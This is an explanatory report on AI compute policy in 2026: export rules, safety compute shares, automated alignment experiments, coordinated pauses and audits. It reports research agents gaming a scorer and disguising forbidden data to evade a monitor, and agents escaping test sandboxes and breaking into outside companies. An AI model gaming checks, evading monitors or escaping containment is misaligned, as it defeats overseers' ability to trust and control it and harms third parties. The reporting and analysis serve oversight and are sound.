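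Data centres in Asia have also lost business. In The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, Ronit Jain, head of the computing exchange Liquid Compute, describes operators trying to sell spare capacity to Americans. His company's price index for the B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This is one businessman's account, and prices had already been falling during October. Idle chips in Singapore show that operators expect to lose Chinese customers, but those customers may find chips elsewhere, as Moonshot has been trying to do in Europe.

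Suppliers also reacted quickly. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times. Aolani, a Singapore company with a contract to serve ByteDance, was losing its financing. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) calls the halt in shipments temporary. If so, part of the disruption comes from uncertainty and may pass once BIS explains how to get a licence.

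Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Mozilla's September estimate was three to six months. The nine-month figure is a guess about the future that also assumes distillation becomes harder, so it can't measure the effect of the rule. Comparing companies would be more useful. DeepSeek is moving to Chinese chips, so if Moonshot's releases slow over the next year and DeepSeek's don't, the chip rule is a likely cause. If both slow equally, distillation safeguards or something else may be responsible.

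### Chinese chips and smuggled ones

Chinese companies have other ways to get compute, most obviously by buying Huawei's chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion operations per second at 4 bits, while Tom's Hardware gives between 35 and 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, depending on the workload. A company would need about 18 to 25 Huawei chips to match one Rubin on that measure, and would have to connect and power all of them. China has plenty of engineers who could do this but not enough chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory. Moonshot, which plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, doesn't think domestic capacity could replace what it rents abroad.

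These limits could ease. A customer that can no longer rent Nvidia chips has more reason to buy Huawei's and to rewrite its software for them, and the money helps Huawei improve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued for selling to China to keep Chinese developers on American technology. He has a commercial interest, but pushing customers toward Huawei is a real drawback of the policy, and it will be years before we know how large it is.

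Smuggling is harder to measure. One network smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of chips, sometimes replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. The rental rule may increase smuggling, because a company that can't rent a chip has a stronger reason to buy one illegally. This year, Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits. Those purchases are legal and probably matter more than smuggling.

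Renting had been the largest of these channels, according to 80,000 Hours. Closing it should therefore reduce the total even if the others grow. The size of the reduction depends on licensing decisions that BIS hasn't yet made.

### More capability from the same chips

Developers can also learn to do more with the compute they have. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, in late November and claims that it matches models three or four times its size. The company's claim is not reliable evidence on its own, but training has been getting more efficient for years, and a shortage of chips gives Chinese developers a strong reason to keep improving it.

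Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why greater efficiency doesn't simply cancel the advantage of having more chips. Greater efficiency lowers the compute needed for a given capability, so more developers can reach it, but it also lets a developer with a great deal of compute build something better than before.

Suppose a capability takes 50 units of compute to build, and one developer has 100 units while another has 10. Only the first can build it. After efficiency doubles three times, the capability takes 6.25 units and both can build it. But the first developer's 100 units can now do what once took 800, and it has moved on to capabilities the second can't reach. The developer with more compute usually stays ahead and finds new dangers first, while older capabilities keep spreading. The lead shrinks if the larger developer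 wastes its extra capacity or if extra compute stops producing better models.

Even a lasting lead in compute protects only the newest capabilities. If training efficiency had doubled every year since OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer could now train an equivalent model with about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, which the threshold cluster could supply in under 90 days. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would come within the cluster's reach in about five and a half years.

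BIS could lower the threshold to keep pace, but it would have to watch many more customers. Halving the threshold every year would bring it from 758 H100s to 24 after five years. That is three servers, which a university department might rent.

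## How a laboratory divides compute between safety and capability research

Export rules affect how much compute a laboratory has, but the laboratory decides what research to use it for. This decision matters because the same AI research skills serve both safety and capability work. A model that runs training experiments can make another model safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the experiments are designed to raise its score on honesty or on hacking. Checking the user's identity doesn't help, because the laboratory's own staff want both kinds of work done.

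The laboratory can still choose how to divide compute between safety research, which includes making models behave as intended (alignment) and preventing misuse, and capability research, which makes models better at tasks. This choice becomes more important as models take over the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that as many copies of an automated researcher can run in parallel as the available compute allows. Once agents do most of the research, giving a safety team less compute will also mean giving it fewer researchers.

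### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. OpenAI expected many of its teams to contribute.

The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI allocated chips in a quarterly budget, and researchers could request more between budgets, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff.

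Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the main claim. The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the problem grew worse after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start.

The promise was also vaguely worded. According to one source, the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the last year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team very little compute until July 2026.

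Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI promised a shrinking share of its compute, because the 20% referred to what it had secured by July 2023. Suppose the company had 100 units then and doubled its stock every year. By the start of the fourth year it would have 800 units, so 20 units would be 2.5% of the total and 5 units about 0.6%.

It was also unclear what counted as alignment work. After the resignations, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. Such tests are useful, but a company needs to run many of them anyway to sell a product. Counting them towards the 20% would have made the promise much easier to keep.

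### Anthropic's figures for July and August 2026

Anthropic disclosed a more specific figure in September 2026, though not as a promise. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in a sample week went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work.

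The 6% is a share of research compute, while OpenAI's 20% was a share of all the compute the company had secured, so the two are not directly comparable. If a company uses half of its chips for research and the other half to serve customers, 6% of its research compute is 3% of its total.

The two percentages also imply that AI-run work used at most half of the research compute, since its safety work alone would otherwise have exceeded 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the compute for all other research was about 4%. Safety's share may be higher in AI-run work because safety experiments are smaller and easier to hand to agents, but that is a guess.

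Press reports differ on what the figures include. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 6% to 12% as "safety monitoring", while Reuters calls it safety work. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and it checked each agent's every action before the agent took it. That monitoring is necessary but differs from research into making the next model safe. If the 6% includes monitoring, the share for safety research is smaller.

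In the same post, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). "Leads" is level 4, where the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its own work from internal records such as Slack messages. The 26% is a share of work, not of compute, and it doesn't show how much of the work Claude leads is safety research.

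### Using agents for alignment research

Extra compute for safety research is more useful if agents can turn it into results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeated the same steps:

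1. The agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
2. A monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The approved method trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents shared their scores and code.

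Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all the benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, and a method that failed to improve one of them would score zero. They also disqualified any method that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

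Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, they also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced almost every fault in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

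The training took little compute. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all the runs, which at half an hour each comes to about 800 chip-hours. The largest cluster of H200s that a Chinese company can rent abroad without a licence could do that much training in a little over an hour. The estimate excludes the compute for scoring the models and running Claude.

Chen and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best attempt scored 65% on a simulated audit, and the released model scored 72%. The agent had optimised for this audit, which covered only the ten faults, so the result doesn't mean that 60 hours of automated work could replace the full training.

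A second monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents disguised forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. The researchers excluded these attempts, but warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a later model might.

The experiment covered only problems with a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents could then make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer would wrongly believe that its next model was safe. If so, extra compute would produce more persuasive research without making the model safer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could also improve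 more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, and each experiment would then take far longer than 30 minutes.

Anthropic published the method's code so that others can align their own models. But someone could probably use much of the same system for capability research by replacing the safety benchmarks with tests of coding or hacking, because the agents work towards whatever scores they are given.

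### How much capability a safety budget costs

Moving compute to safety reduces capability research by less than the amount moved if some safety work also improves capability, an effect called spillover. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of research compute and raises the safety share from 10% to 30%. The table compares the capability input when there is no spillover and when half of each unit of safety work also advances capability.

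| Safety share | Capability input, no spillover | Capability input, half spillover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 + 5 = 95 |
| 30% | 70 | 70 + 15 = 85 |
| Reduction | 22% | 11% |

A cut in research compute can also be expressed as a delay. If the laboratory's research compute doubles every year and its progress depends only on compute, a 22% cut puts it about 19 weeks behind where it would have been, and an 11% cut about 8 weeks.

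Spillover also means that capability gains more from the safety budget, which is a drawback for anyone who wants safety to catch up. The drawback is small in this example because the safety input triples either way. The ratio of safety input to capability input rises by a factor of 3.9 without spillover and 3.4 with it. The real amount of spillover is unknown and surely differs between projects. Reducing unsupported claims makes a product more useful to customers, so a product team would want that work done anyway. Research on detecting a model that hides its intentions probably helps sales much less.

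Benchmarks can hide the difference between safety and capability research. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and found that many of the scores rose with capability and with training compute. A company could therefore build a larger model and report its higher safety score as progress in safety research without having done any.

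The experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids part of this problem, since it compares a model before and after a short round of training, so a better score can't come from building a larger model. But its capability check rejects only methods that make the model less capable, so a method that made it both safer and more capable would pass. If researchers also reported each method's capability gains, outsiders would have a first measurement of spillover.

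### Reserving compute for safety

Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety research keeps managers from cutting it at each budget meeting in favor of capability work. A capability project can lead to a better product by a certain date, whereas a safety project often aims to reduce a risk that nobody can measure well. Even managers who value safety may therefore choose the product quarter after quarter. With a fixed share, the laboratory decides once, before it knows which product will need the compute.

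Each time a laboratory finishes a new model, it could also reserve the model for safety work for a while before using it to help build the next one. The model could look for flaws in the laboratory's own security, improve the monitoring of agents and test new safeguards. Suppose the new model doubles the speed of research and the laboratory reserves it for safety for four weeks. In that time, the safety teams would do work that would have taken eight weeks at the old speed. Capability teams would continue with the old model and lose the equivalent of two weeks of work with the new one. This would delay capability research much less than stopping it would, and it would give the laboratory something like the adaptation buffer that outside defenders get from a delayed release.

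IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes a conditional version. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a laboratory passed a threshold, policymakers would give it incentives to move compute and staff to safer work, such as making automated research safer, helping society withstand attacks, or helping more people use existing models. Laboratories would lose nothing while the risk was low, but somebody would have to notice in time that a threshold had been passed, and the laboratory may be the only one with the evidence.

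### Objections to a fixed share

A company can meet a target for safety compute by relabelling projects. Suppose that 6% of its research compute goes purely to safety and another 14% to projects that serve safety and capabilities equally. Anthropic's counting rule treats the mixed projects as capability work, so the safety share is 6%. If the company counts them as safety instead, the share rises to 20% with no change in how the compute is used. Anthropic's rule is better for a pledge because it removes most of the reward for relabelling. However, someone still has to judge whether a project serves both purposes equally or mainly serves safety, and a company under pressure to reach 20% has a reason to classify more projects as mainly safety.

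Safety research may also be limited by something other than compute. The automated experiments needed little compute, and a small team with a fifth of a large company's chips might struggle to use them well. More agents also produce more work for people to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Extra safety agents could leave reviewers with a backlog like the one Project Glasswing left for open-source maintainers.

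This is a good reason to let a team leave part of its share unused, but it doesn't justify refusing the team compute. A laboratory could guarantee that it will approve safety requests up to 20% of its compute and let other teams borrow what the safety teams don't use. Such a guarantee would have helped the Superalignment team, whose more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips, according to one of Kahn's sources. The guarantee should also cover compute for the agents and tools that help people review results.

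The hardest objection to answer is that rivals gain ground. American developers led the best Chinese open-weight models by about four months in the summer of 2026. In the example above, raising the safety share to 30% would erase all of that lead without spillover and about half of it with spillover. If the company that moves ahead is less careful, the world could end up less safe.

These figures probably overstate the loss, since progress also depends on people and ideas, and a company could raise its safety share gradually. A laboratory can also publish its safety methods, as Anthropic did with its research agents, and these can help rivals' models. Still, a company that expects its competitors to keep their safety shares low has a reason to keep its own low. A common minimum would weaken that reason, but each company would need a way to check that the others met it.

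### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor would have to start with a record of all the chips the laboratory owns or rents and the hours they ran, divided into research, training models for release, and serving customers. Without this total, a laboratory could raise its safety share by moving a large capability project from "research" to "training for release". The record should cover the whole year, because a pause in capability training would raise a single week's safety share without adding any safety work.

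The auditor would also need a record of each job's purpose, written before the job ran, and the laboratory's rule for classifying projects that mix safety and capability research. Checking every job would take too long, but the auditor could pick 400 chip-hours at random from the year's records and have independent reviewers classify the jobs they belong to. If the reviewers classify 20% of those chip-hours as safety work, the true share is probably between 16% and 24%, assuming they judge the jobs correctly. That is accurate enough to distinguish a laboratory that devotes 20% of its compute to safety from one that devotes 6%. The sample should include the compute that runs the research agents as well as the compute for their experiments.

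Refused requests would show whether safety teams got the chips they asked for. The auditor should also look at what the safety work produced, because a company can meet a target by running experiments whose results nobody uses.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive, since records of large experiments reveal what a company plans to build. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore suggests sharing some figures only with outside auditors or officials, and recommends that governments develop confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. These totals would help policymakers follow the trend but couldn't show whether one company had kept its promise. The paper also notes that companies still need systems for classifying how they use compute.

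METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set a partial precedent for outside review when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) published both its original review and a version that anticipated Anthropic's changes. It recommended the original to readers because that version assessed the report as METR first received it. An auditor of compute would need the same freedom to publish findings before the company could correct its figures.

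Outside review isn't yet routine, even at Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an external review of its risk reports but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary. The evaluators could audit the division of compute if their access includes job records and budget decisions, which many employees may not see.

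## The 2026 attempts to slow down together

A company that spends more compute on safety research, or delays a risky model, may fall behind rivals that do neither. Each developer's best choice depends on what the others choose, and all of them may end up worse off than if they had agreed. Employees, companies and governments all tried to address this coordination problem in 2026, with modest results.

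### Two developers and four outcomes

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each built a model with a dangerous capability. Each can restrict its model to a few defenders or release it to everyone. The table gives invented scores for how much each developer likes each outcome, taking both profit and safety into account. A's score comes first.

| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
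| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restricts, A gets 3 by restricting and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by restricting and 1 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had restricted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI laboratories in July. Trust alone doesn't solve the problem, because A gains by releasing even when it is certain that B will restrict.

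If the score for releasing alone drops from 4 to 2, mutual restriction becomes stable, meaning neither developer can gain by switching alone. When B restricts, A gets 3 by restricting and only 2 by releasing, and the same holds for B when A restricts. Mutual release is still stable too, because a developer that restricts alone gets 0 instead of 1. Each developer's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other to restrict. If A thinks B will restrict with probability p, A gets an average of 3p by restricting and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, by releasing. Restricting is better if p is above one half.

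### What could change the scores

Liability could lower the payoff from releasing a model. Suppose a release has a 20% chance of causing damage for which the developer must pay 10 points. The expected payment is 2 points, which lowers the developer's payoff from 4 to 2 if it releases alone and from 1 to −1 if its rival also releases. Restricting is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither developer needs to trust the other. Real liability would probably be weaker, because a victim may be unable to prove which model an attacker used.

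Shared rules with fines can have the same effect if they bind everyone who could release a similar model, because a rule that binds only one developer leaves that developer with the payoff of 0.

Verification mainly affects trust. If A can check that B is restricting its model, p rises. Verification also reduces the advantage of cheating, because a rival that discovers a secret project early has time to respond.

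The value of restricting alone depends on how far behind the nearest rival is. A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind can hold a model back for a few months and lose little. If restricting alone were worth 0.5 instead of 0, and releasing alone were worth 2, A would restrict whenever it saw more than a one-in-three chance that B would too.

Developers also face this choice again with every new model. Suppose releasing alone is still worth 4 points, and each developer restricts until the other cheats, then releases forever. Cheating gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round, so it leaves a developer worse off overall if the developer values each round at more than a third of the one before. This reasoning fails if a developer or a government believes that one breakthrough will decide everything. President Trump seems to believe something like this. In November he told reporters,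 "Whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's term for AI (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*).

### Pausing alone

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate, even if that meant accepting the 0 in the table. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes sense as self-protection, but it removes the promise when the race is closest and a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

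A company can more easily keep a promise to slow down if the promise applies only when its competitors slow down too. A Lawfare article on competition law quotes a market-leading AI company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such offers can lead to mutual restriction if at least two companies make them and somebody can check that they comply.

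In the summer, companies paused training without any agreement. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test and broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also entered outside organisations' systems during tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after another agent got round its internet restrictions.

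The pauses don't fit the simple table, which leaves out the harm an accident does to the company that causes it. A developer whose agents break into other companies faces lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps new laws, which made carrying on less attractive whatever its rivals did. The pauses show that companies will stop for a few weeks after an embarrassing failure of their own, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a risk mainly to other people.

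### The July letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could predict exactly how much this would speed up progress.

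They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers* that these tools would make a slowdown possible if one ever became necessary. The request was modest, which helps explain why so many people signed it, including senior executives whose companies were still racing. But it addressed a real gap, because a promise to slow down is of little use if nobody can check whether it is being kept.

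In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and because agents had gone far beyond their task in the Hugging Face attack. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved this way could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

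The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
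3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expressed support. The order of the steps fits the model well, because an agreement to slow down becomes safe to join only after evaluators have raised each company's confidence that the others are keeping their word. But evaluators inside one company can't tell it what its competitors are doing unless those competitors admit evaluators too and let them report what they find.

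Amodei's position also invites suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company in first place has the most to gain from keeping the current ranking. This is a good reason for somebody other than the leading companies to set the limits, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

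Amodei seems to accept part of this. He had already complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five central elements, which Amodei presents as a minimum. thezvi objects to Anthropic's strategy of racing to build powerful AI so that it can set an example of responsible practice. Other companies may copy its safety measures, but the race also leads them to speed up.

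### What a limit on training compute would require

Companies or states that agreed to slow down would need something they could measure. Training compute is the obvious candidate because chips are much easier to count than ideas. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s training a model at 16 bits and 40% of their top speed, as in the earlier example of the chip rule's threshold, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

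Suppose the parties agreed that nobody would use more than 10^26 operations on one model. They would first have to decide which operations count, because developers train a model in several rounds, abandon some attempts and use older models to write training data for new ones. If only the first round counted, a developer could move its extra compute to later rounds, so the limit would have to cover everything that went into the finished model.

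Inspectors would then need to know where the chips are, which is the easiest part when the site is large. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A power company would notice, and so would anyone with satellite images of the building. But locating the chips would not show how they are used, since the same chips could serve customers for eleven months and be used to break the limit in the twelfth.

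To catch that, inspectors would need records of what the chips did. Laboratories already divide chips among teams and can track how long each job runs, so they can estimate the compute behind their own models fairly well. An embedded evaluator could compare those records with chip purchases and electricity bills, and could check a random sample of them for large runs. A 29-day run on all 100,000 chips would take up about 8% of the chip-days in a year, so an evaluator who checked 50 random chip-days would miss it only about 1.5% of the time. If the forbidden run took up 1% of the chip-days, the evaluator would miss it about 60% of the time.

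These figures assume that the records are honest and that an evaluator can recognise a forbidden job, and neither is certain. A model learning by trial and error spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. To make the records testable, the developer could save copies of the model during training. An inspector could then pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on trusted machines and check whether the result matched. A match would confirm the declared training, but it couldn't rule out a second model on hidden chips.

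Companies in one country could probably make such a system work with evaluators they all trusted. Two rival states would find it much harder, because neither is likely to let the other's inspectors read the records of a data centre that is also used for military work. For now, each can estimate the other's total computing capacity from chip sales, buildings and power use, but that is not nearly enough to verify a limit on a single model.

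A compute limit would also only partly address the fear behind the July letter. Developers learn to do more with the same compute every year, so a fixed limit would slow progress but not stop it. Automated research can also produce a better training method through thousands of small experiments, each far below any plausible limit. A cap on a company's total research compute would cover those experiments, but inspectors would then have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

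### How competition law bears on a joint pause

A company may pause on its own, but two competitors that agree to pause may be breaking American competition law, which generally treats an agreement between rivals to restrict what they sell as illegal in itself. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Courts judge many other forms of cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition.

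Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as running joint safety tests, sharing information and pooling resources. A joint pause is the hardest case because its purpose is to delay products.

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, which raises few legal problems. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, which looks most like an illegal agreement. The third also involves an agreement, but a single auditor tests every company's models and a failure by any model triggers the pause, so competitors have less room to choose a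 convenient moment. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause, so companies don't need an agreement.

Congress could protect some kinds of safety cooperation by law. In March, Lawfare published a quicker proposal, for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The guidance would help with shared tests, but it may not reassure a company that wants to join a pause, since it wouldn't bind the courts and customers could still sue. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

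A good reason to keep some of this legal risk is that the few companies at the frontier could use a safety agreement to protect their position from smaller rivals, which is close to Karpf's worry about Anthropic. An exemption limited to pauses that an outside body starts and ends would make this harder than a general exemption for anything companies call safety.

### The White House accord

The administration chose to work with the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach as preferable to regulation.

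The companies promised four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that the models were breaking into outside systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an independent external auditor or evaluator would check it again. A board committee would receive the results and make sure the company fixed any problems. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

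None of these four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models, so the accord does not change the incentive to release a model while others hold back. Its external auditors could still become part of a system for verifying limits, but they would need to use similar tests and share their findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and truthfully say that it had complied.

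By December, the accord had a timetable. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. A company can take all of these steps without slowing down. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the government's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October, was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That puts the deadline at about the beginning of February.

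### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China had tried to talk about AI before. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Later that year, both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The second Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

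American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The American and Chinese statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except for the American insistence on "super intelligence".

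Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* that an incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the warnings. He suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could be one trigger for a warning. Events like the Hugging Face attack make this a practical concern, since a government that finds a foreign agent in its hospitals' computers could easily mistake an accident for an attack.

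US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the next round of talks was still due and that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. It is unclear whether the governments held a separate round that month.

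Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military actions. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which actions count as major. By early December, the two countries had a shared principle for military AI and the outline of a warning system, but they had announced no limit on training or releasing models.

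### Export rules and the talks

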